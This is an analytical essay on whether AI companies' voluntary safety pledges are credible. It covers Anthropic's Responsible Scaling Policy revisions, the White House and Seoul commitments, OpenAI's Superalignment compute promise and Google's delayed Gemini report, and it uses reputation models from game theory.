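### What Anthropic promised in 2023

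The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level specified the precautions needed for models with certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its newest model, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and act without human help.

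The central sentence, printed in bold, committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level.

Anthropic also said it would test a model each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold, and at least every three months. If a test showed warning signs and the next level's precautions were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the danger. If the danger was real, Anthropic would resume training only after defining the next level and putting its containment measures in place, which at ASL-3 meant mainly protection against theft. A pause might last weeks if the missing precaution was familiar, or years if nobody yet knew how to build it.

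Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", and gave the danger of a "race to the bottom" as its reason. It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic could also amend the document if its board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The company expected most amendments to be small.

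### Exceptions for what rivals do

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, that the second version of the policy, from October 2024, broadened the exception for rivals. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the wording. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would be adding little to the risk. Anthropic had rejected similar reasoning in the 2023 footnote. If it lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Yet Anthropic still opened the document by describing its policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

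Smaller changes made the pledge easier to keep. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying the shorter one led to rushed work. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also lists ways it had fallen short of the first version, including finishing a round of tests three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what those safeguards had to prevent.

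OpenAI wrote a similar exception into its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own. It first had to confirm that this had happened, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's footnote set no such minimum, and it could apply before the rival had released anything.

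Such clauses narrow a promise but may make the rest of it more credible. A lab loses the most by pausing when a careless rival is about to overtake it, so a promise that leaves out this case is easier to keep in other cases. But one careless lab can release all the others. If three labs have safeguards of strength 10, 9 and 3, and each may drop to just above its weakest capable rival, the first two can both drop to just above 3. An opportunist can also claim the exception falsely, since outsiders rarely know how well a rival protects its models. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment would at least let outsiders see that it had used the clause.

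### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the general promise to pause. It divided the rest of the policy into plans Anthropic would carry out whatever others did and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One of them is security strong enough to stop theft by most governments' hackers, which older versions had required for Anthropic's own future models.

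Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, the executive responsible for the policy, the channels for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". It also added Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in certain cases. These reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve.

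Some promises to delay remain in an appendix on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic first defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
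| Competitors have strong safety measures | All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better precaution | The precaution is significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

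In all three rows, Anthropic has to act only if it has good evidence about its competitors, and it concedes in the appendix that it will often lack enough information. A lab that doesn't know whether it leads may therefore go ahead. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could relax if rivals did not match them, and now starts from looser ones that it will tighten if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

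The latest version found of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026. The three situations are unchanged. Since April, Anthropic has also stated in the appendix that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. This statement is not binding, and Anthropic called it a clarification. The definition of a highly capable model has changed more. Anthropic now asks whether its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or whether AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. In July it added that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

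METR's time horizons now double about twice as fast as they did between 2019 and 2025. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on which measure of progress counts and how much of the speed-up came from automation, and the policy leaves both judgments to Anthropic.

### When an opportunist keeps its word

Economists who study reputation ask when a player who cares nothing for honesty would still keep a promise. Suppose that outsiders' trust is worth *V* to a lab in every period, through easier recruitment, say, or more patient legislators. An opportunist could gain *G*, once, by breaking its promise. Everyone would notice, and nobody would trust it again. It would lose *V* in the next period and in every later one, and with a discount factor of *δ* these losses are worth

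*δV* + *δ*²*V* + *δ*³*V* + … = *δV* / (1 − *δ*)

today. The opportunist keeps its promise as long as *G* is below this sum. With *V* = 1, the limit is 0.9/0.1 = 9 at a discount factor of 0.9, and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 at a discount factor of 0.6. A patient opportunist therefore turns down anything worth less than nine periods of trust, while an impatient one gives in to a gain worth two.

A patient lab can behave like the impatient one if it expects the race to end soon. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance each period that some lab wins decisively and past promises stop mattering. Future trust then matters only if the race continues, which has a two-in-three chance each period, so the discount factor of 0.9 is effectively 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, and the limit falls from 9 to 1.5. If the lab instead knows that exactly three more periods remain, its future trust is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 2.4,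 and that value falls to zero by the last period.

The promise can also fail if the gain from breaking it keeps growing. Suppose that gain is 2 in the first year and doubles every year, while trust stays worth 1 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, future trust is worth 9 in total, and the gain exceeds that in the fourth year, when it reaches 16. Outsiders who foresee this will not trust the lab from the fourth year on. The lab then has no future trust to protect in the third year, so it would break its promise then, and outsiders will not trust it in that year either. The same reasoning applies to the second year and then the first. Trust could survive if its value grew as fast as the gain from breaking the promise, but this is unlikely for a pause pledge, which falls due when the lab has just built its most valuable model yet.

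### Reputation when the game has an end

This backward reasoning troubled economists because it implies that reputation should never work in any game with a known last round. Reinhard Selten described the puzzle in 1978 using a chain store that faces a local challenger in one town after another. The store might fight the first few with ruinously low prices to frighten off the rest. In the last town it has no one left to frighten, so it won't fight there. It then has no reason to fight in the town before, and so on back to the first.

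*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) showed that the result changes if challengers see even a small chance that the store prefers to fight. An ordinary store will then fight in the early rounds to keep them unsure.

The same mathematics applies to promises. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10 percent chance that a lab is a commitment type, which always keeps its word, and that otherwise it is an opportunist. They trust the lab in a given round only if they think it is at least 50 percent likely to keep its promise. Suppose also that the gain from breaking the promise is always below the limit worked out above.

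| Rounds left, including this one | Belief that the lab is a commitment type | Chance that it keeps its promise this round |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The table is easiest to work out backward from the last round. In that round an opportunist always breaks its promise, so outsiders trust the lab only if they put the probability that it is a commitment type at 0.50 or higher. With two rounds left, an opportunist keeps its promise just often enough for a kept promise to raise that probability to 0.50. With three left, a kept promise has to raise it to 0.25, and with four left, to 0.125. Since the probability starts at 0.10, the overall chance of a kept promise with four rounds left is 0.10/0.125, or 0.80. In the last three rounds outsiders are indifferent between trusting the lab and not trusting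 it, and they trust it only some of the time.

Adding a hundred earlier rounds to the game would not change how it ends. It would not raise outsiders' belief that the lab is a commitment type either, because an opportunist behaves the same way until four rounds are left. Anthropic met its ASL-3 requirements in 2025, and says in its announcement of version 3.0 that it did so at reasonable cost to the company (Anthropic, 2026). An opportunist might have done the same, so meeting the requirements shows little about what Anthropic would have done when the next level became expensive.

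Fudenberg and Levine reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). They studied one long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones, with no last round. If the short-lived players see any chance that the long-lived player is a type that always takes the action it would most like to commit to, a sufficiently patient player can do nearly as well as if it could publicly bind itself to that action.

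In the lab example, outsiders refuse to trust the lab only when they think it less than 50 percent likely to keep its promise. Each time it keeps the promise anyway, their belief that it is a commitment type more than doubles, from 0.10 to over 0.20, then over 0.40, then over 0.80. A fourth doubling would take the probability above 1, so they can refuse at most three times. If three refusals come at the start, the lab loses 3 percent of the total value of being trusted forever at a discount factor of 0.99, but 78 percent at 0.6. The argument also requires outsiders to see the lab keep its promise even while they distrust it. With a pause pledge, they have nothing to observe until the condition for pausing arises, which may happen only once.

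Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) comes closest to what critics of labs fear. A decision-maker relies on an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy, and some decisions matter more than others. An enemy gives honest advice on less important decisions so that the decision-maker is more likely to believe a lie later. When a decision is important enough, the enemy lies, and the decision-maker never believes it again. Until then, its record can look exactly like a friend's. Similarly, a lab that kept its easy safety promises so that people would believe the difficult one could have the same record as a sincere lab.

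### Where labs depart from the models

In all of these models of reputation, everyone can see whether the player kept its word. Under Anthropic's old policy, the duty to pause depended on whether an AI model had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic judged that itself. The evidence was often unclear. Anthropic reports that its models came to pass most of the quick tests in biology, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but that passing them did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial did not settle the question either, partly because stronger models came out before such studies finished.

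The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason to judge its models' abilities leniently. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, because it would have required a pause or slowdown. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

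Outsiders have trouble checking this. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 appeared, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Either an honest lab or an opportunistic one could have published that statement. If outsiders had a 20 percent chance of recognizing a lenient judgment as a breach, the limit of 9 would fall to 1.8.

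The models also assume that the lab values the trust of the people who stop trusting it. The people most upset in 2026 were AI safety researchers and their allies. Their opinion affects recruitment and perhaps legislation, but a customer choosing a coding tool may not care, and an investor may be relieved to hear that the company will not stop for years. If most of the value of being trusted comes from customers and investors, a lab loses far less than *δV*/(1 − *δ*) by breaking a pause pledge.

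A lab's staff also changes over time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments he later worked to remove. So when outsiders judge a company's type, they are partly guessing who will run its safety policy in three years.

The player in these models can only keep or break a promise, but a lab can also rewrite one. Anthropic rewrote its promise, which is why people still disagree about what happened.

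### A broken promise, an honest revision, or a condition that was always there

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on, and that it had benefited from their reliance. He does not argue that Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would, and he knows of almost nobody who does. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses. When a critic said it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and pointed to the sentence in bold. Another employee, Drake Thomas, has since conceded that much of the policy's first version and many statements by staff made the commitments look far more ironclad than they now are. Thomas says this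 reflected poor judgment, including his own.

The press largely agreed with this reading. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's earlier statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety work fell behind.

Others say that the promise was always conditional, but the policy's texts support this reading only from October 2024. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and METR's first essay on such policies, in 2023, suggested a clause that would let a careful developer continue if others rushed ahead and it had exhausted its other options. But in 2023 Anthropic explicitly rejected rivals' dangerous models as an excuse, made an exception only for an extreme emergency, and told readers to expect "difficult, binding constraints". Even the broader clause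 of 2024 applied only if a rival had passed a threshold first or was about to. Under version 3.0, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic may be the first to cross one. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

Anthropic presents the change as an honest revision of a plan that had stopped making sense, and gives three reasons: the thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements at higher levels. It cites the research organization RAND, which judged that nobody can yet achieve the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic adds in the new policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

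Karnofsky's own account differs in places. He says the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news and that faults in the policy's design were the main reason for the change. Anthropic calls the difficulty a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them were careful. Karnofsky doubts that it is even a prisoner's dilemma, since he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. If he is right, the promise was never self-committing in Farrell and Rabin's sense, because others' belief in it gave Anthropic no additional reason to keep it.

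The dates complicate the claim of an honest revision. Karnofsky began pressing for the new approach in February 2025, and Thomas says staff could read early discussion of something similar that January. Yet the version of the policy that Anthropic published in May 2025 still contained the "public commitment". This doesn't prove bad faith, because the company had not yet decided, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before its release. But for about a year, outsiders were relying on a promise that the person leading its revision wanted to remove.

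Anthropic withdrew the pledge openly, before it had to choose between pausing and breaking it. Mowshowitz gives it credit for that, and it deserves credit, but the openness is weak evidence about its type, because an opportunist might also have revised the pledge early. That depends on how people punish the two acts. Suppose an open revision permanently halves the value of trust, from 1 to 0.5 a year, while breaking the pledge when it falls due ends trust. At a discount factor of 0.9, revising now leaves future trust worth 4.5, while waiting two years and then breaking the pledge gives only 0.9 + 0.81, or about 1.7. An opportunist would therefore revise now. Waiting would be better only if the pledge fell due in seven years or more. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that a change at the last possible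 moment might have sent a much worse signal.

Williams and Freund consider two alternatives to dropping the pledge. Anthropic could have kept it and paused, and so fallen behind. Or it could have kept it and later used the exception for rivals, which would have tempted it to call its own added risk small even if it was not. They prefer what Anthropic did, which was to drop the pledge, explain why and publish more information. They reacted negatively at first, and they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public pledge would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They worry less about this than other critics do, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

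The record supports parts of all three accounts. Anthropic broke its 2023 promise in the ordinary sense that it said it would do something whatever its rivals did and later said it would not. It did so by amending the promise, it gave reasons that a careful lab could hold, and anyone who read the footnotes had some warning from October 2024. The three accounts assign blame differently but lead to nearly the same forecast, that a lab will change a voluntary pause pledge when keeping it would soon require a large sacrifice.

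### What a pause pledge now conveys

Karnofsky himself does not believe that any frontier AI company will unilaterally stop or significantly slow its work because of a policy of this kind. He helped invent such policies and works for the lab best known for them, so this statement goes against his interest, although it also helps justify the change he was defending.

Listeners can judge a lab's pledge by how likely it is to produce a pause if a model really does become dangerous. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 50 percent chance that the lab's own assessors will declare that the condition for pausing has been met, a 30 percent chance that no exception for rivals then applies, and a 50 percent chance that the lab will then keep its word. The chance of a pause is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. If the lab were certain to keep its word, the chance would still be only 15 percent,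 so even a sincere pledge can be unlikely to produce a pause. Whether a lab's leaders mean what they say may therefore matter less than who decides that a model is dangerous and what the pledge allows the lab to do if a rival is careless.

Removing the exception for rivals would raise the chance of a pause to 25 percent if nothing else changed. But the lab would then have promised to pause in the cases where pausing would hurt it most, so it would be less likely to keep its word. Letting an outsider declare the condition met has less of this drawback. If that raised the first probability from 50 to 90 percent, the overall chance would rise from 7.5 to 13.5 percent, and a breach would be easier to see.

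Listeners also now learn less when a lab makes no pledge. In the Bayes test, a careful lab always promised to pause, so a lab that refused had to be careless. Anthropic has now published a serious argument that a careful lab should refuse. If careful and careless labs become equally likely to make a pledge, listeners learn nothing from whether a lab makes one. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and worry that some will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their promises without publishing more in return.

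Promises to publish are easier to believe than promises to pause. Anyone can check whether a Risk Report has appeared within six months, and Anthropic gives up far less by producing one than it would by stopping work, so even an impatient opportunist would probably publish it. It is harder to tell whether the report is candid. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy's text forces the report to be good, but hopes that comparison between companies will. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out.

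Anthropic has already both strengthened and weakened these newer promises. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. In July it stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised at least 200 employees access, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. It recorded both changes in a public log, so outsiders could at least see what had changed and when.

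Mowshowitz now treats all such statements as intentions, and he objects when Anthropic's staff call them commitments. He has said that he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period despite significant harm to its own interests.

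## Pledges made to governments at the White House and in Seoul

Anthropic wrote its pause pledge alone, so it could change the pledge without anyone else's agreement. In 2023 and 2024, governments persuaded labs and other technology companies to sign shared lists of promises whose wording no single company could change. The signatories of each list promised much the same things, so outsiders could also compare the companies.

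### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help users recognize AI-made audio and images, publish a safety report with each significant new model, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

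The promises took effect at once and were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The list set no later deadlines and no penalties. Promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any released at the time.

On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a second list of pledges at a summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) names 16 companies, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to state at what point a model's risks would become intolerable and what the company would then do. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders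 took part in assessing risks, and to give reasons for any change in their approach.

Outsiders could check whether a company had published a framework by February 2025, released a safety report with a new model, or paid rewards for reported flaws, but not who had access to its model weights or how hard its red team had tried. Other promises, such as the White House commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams", were so broad that it is hard to say what would break them.

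### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 signatories. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A "no" therefore means they found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security measures would still get a "no".

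The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 percent. Scores varied even more between promises than between companies.

| Promise | What outsiders could see | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Help users recognize AI-made audio and images | Published tools and technical standards | 92 |
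| Share information about risks | Membership of industry bodies, agreements with governments | 53 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Public reward schemes | 34 |
| Protect model weights | Only what the company chose to describe | 17 |

The top score is inflated because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent. For the security of model weights, Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 percent in one place, but the company scores they describe imply an average of 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on that promise. They may have had good reasons for secrecy, but at least one company had published evidence on each part of the promise, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

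All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but this reveals little about what type of company each one is, because such reports are also advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

The scores also can't show whether signing changed anyone's behavior. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies in that group may have promised to do things they were going to do anyway.

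### Who met the Seoul deadline

METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories as having published a framework. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that failed to honor the commitment, which fits METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures.

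More than a year later, little had changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 3, 2026, covers nine companies, seven of which had signed in Seoul. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still hadn't published a framework. The index describes Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", but bases this on Anthropic's own survey answers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. That may influence its grades, but it hardly affects whether a framework exists. Mistral, which received an F overall, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. That may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it doesn't explain the missing framework.

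The frameworks that companies did publish commit them to much less than the Seoul text suggests. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all 12 against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, but a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Eight companies appear in both studies.

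| Company | White House commitments, score by Wang and colleagues (%) | Seoul framework, score by Stelling and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 | 33 |
| Anthropic | 80 | 34 |
| Google | 77 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 73 | 18 |
| Amazon | 67 | 18 |
| Meta | 67 | 21 |
| Nvidia | 50 | 16 |
| Cohere | 43 | 8 |

The first column counts published evidence that a company did something. The second grades only the text of a promise, against a demanding standard, so a company could score well there without doing what it promised. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside the leading group may find ambitious documents easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third with 24 percent, though SaferAI, the graders' organization, had helped write G42's framework.

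Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and often left it unclear who would decide. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

Some of the wording also became weaker. In February 2025 xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities and a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In July xAI released Grok 4, whose scores on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final version of the framework, in August, contained neither the thresholds nor the testing commitment. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for some of the changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made, although every signatory had promised in Seoul to give reasons. They note that Anthropic did explain why it dropped its pause pledge.

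The Seoul text set a precise deadline, so outsiders could agree on which companies had missed it. But it specified the content only loosely, which left the companies that met the deadline considerable freedom over what to promise.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, the month of the first White House commitments, OpenAI separately announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised that, over the following four years, this work would get 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, which then disbanded the team.

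Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received close to 20 percent and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

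OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him, wrote that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and argued for rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was then developing. According to Kahn's report, their reply did not account for the 20 percent.

The promise gave a percentage and a period, but one of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the percentage. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, a team that got 1 percent in its first year was on schedule, and nobody could have shown a breach before 2027. Even the end of the team doesn't strictly prove that OpenAI broke the promise, because the company could have spent the computing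 power on the same research elsewhere in the organization.

The promise also required a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power over time, because it was based on what the company had secured by July 2023. If a lab's computing power grows tenfold in four years, a fifth of the original amount is 2 percent of the new total.

Outsiders learned about the shortfall only because staff talked, and staff had strong reasons not to. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back former employees' shares if they criticized the company. Altman said he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its paperwork. All of Kahn's sources on the computing power were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the refusals had begun. But they agreed that the team was badly short of it, Leike said much the same under his own name, and OpenAI gave no figure in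 reply. OpenAI probably did not keep its promise as most people understood it in 2023.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which a lab describes how it built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House, in Seoul and to the G7 group of wealthy democracies. Google DeepMind told them on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

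According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google then published a model card on April 16 that didn't mention outside testing. On April 28 it added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. A longer report appeared in late June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it in March.

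Google has a stronger defense on timing than the headlines suggest. The White House list required a report for every significant public release but set no date, and Google could say that an experimental version was not yet a full release. Its position on outside testing is weaker. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain how, if at all, governments were involved in assessing risks, and Nolan and Kahn report that Google did not answer direct questions about this in April.

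The White House list covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. Google could hardly have argued that this excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it was advertising that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". OpenAI made a similar argument when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that this was not a frontier model because other OpenAI models outperformed it. The wording of the White House list gave this argument some support.

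### Why a vague promise barely moves belief

In the previous section's reputation models, everyone sees whether a player keeps its word. But in both of these disputes, people who had read the same promise disagreed about whether the lab had broken it. Economists call this problem *imperfect monitoring*. Outsiders see only a signal of what the lab did, and good and bad conduct can produce the same signal. Even trained scorers have this difficulty. Two of the researchers behind the White House study separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and disagreed on 117, largely because the commitments were ambiguous.

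Suppose outsiders think there is a 30 percent chance that a lab is careful. The lab could make a precise pledge to publish a safety report within 30 days of every release, or a vague one to report on safety "in a timely and appropriate way". The chances in the first two rows are invented, and Bayes' rule gives the beliefs in the last two.

| | Precise pledge | Vague pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a careful lab appears to keep it | 0.95 | 0.80 |
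| Chance that a careless lab appears to keep it | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Belief that the lab is careful after it appears to keep the pledge | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Belief after it appears to break the pledge | 0.03 | 0.22 |

A lab that meets the precise pledge four times in a row raises outsiders' belief above 0.90. With the vague pledge, it would need 23 good impressions in a row. Even a careful lab makes a bad impression one time in five, so this would take about 120 releases on average.

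The vague pledge also gives a lab little reason to behave well. Suppose full trust is worth 100 to the lab and partial trust proportionally less. Publishing on time instead of missing the date raises belief from 0.03 to 0.50, which is worth 47. Under the vague pledge, a good impression is worth only about 11 more than a bad one, and careful conduct raises the chance of making a good impression by 10 percentage points, so careful conduct is worth about 1. A lab that cares only about its reputation will skip any safety work that costs more than that.

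In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004), the economists Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that, under fairly general conditions, a careless lab can't keep benefiting from a vague pledge forever. If outsiders are still unsure after a very long record whether a lab is committed or opportunistic, they must expect both types to behave almost identically, since otherwise the record would have revealed which it was. They will then attribute a bad signal to chance, so an opportunist loses almost nothing by cutting corners. But cutting corners makes its signals worse, and outsiders eventually learn what it is. Fudenberg and Levine's more hopeful result still holds, because a patient lab can get most of the benefit of its reputation before that reputation fades.

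A false reputation can last only if something keeps renewing outsiders' uncertainty about how careful the lab is. A change of leadership might do this, because the new managers could be more or less careful than the old ones.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the fading takes, and vagueness slows it down. With the numbers above, if a careless lab made the vague pledge, belief would take about 50 releases, on average, to fall from 0.30 to 0.10, which is about a decade at five major releases a year. Under the precise pledge, one missed date would be enough to lower belief that far.

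### A standard to cite

Supporters of voluntary pledges reply that a promise can be useful even if it reveals little about the lab that made it. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks labs' commitments, argues that announcing a good practice makes a lab more likely to follow it and encourages other labs to do the same. Staff, journalists and lawmakers can also hold a lab to a public pledge.

The Gemini dispute gives this argument some support. Nolan and Kahn could report an apparent breach rather than just a late document because Google had signed specific texts. Sixty lawmakers later relied on the same Seoul commitments. Google added its line about external testers twelve days after publishing the model card. It may have been responding to critics, although it could have planned the change anyway. At OpenAI, staff could measure their budget against the promised 20 percent. If OpenAI had promised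 "substantial resources" instead, Kahn's sources could have said that the team was short of computing power but not that the company had broken its promise.

In both disputes, however, the critics relied on the most specific wording they could find. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to advance privacy. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

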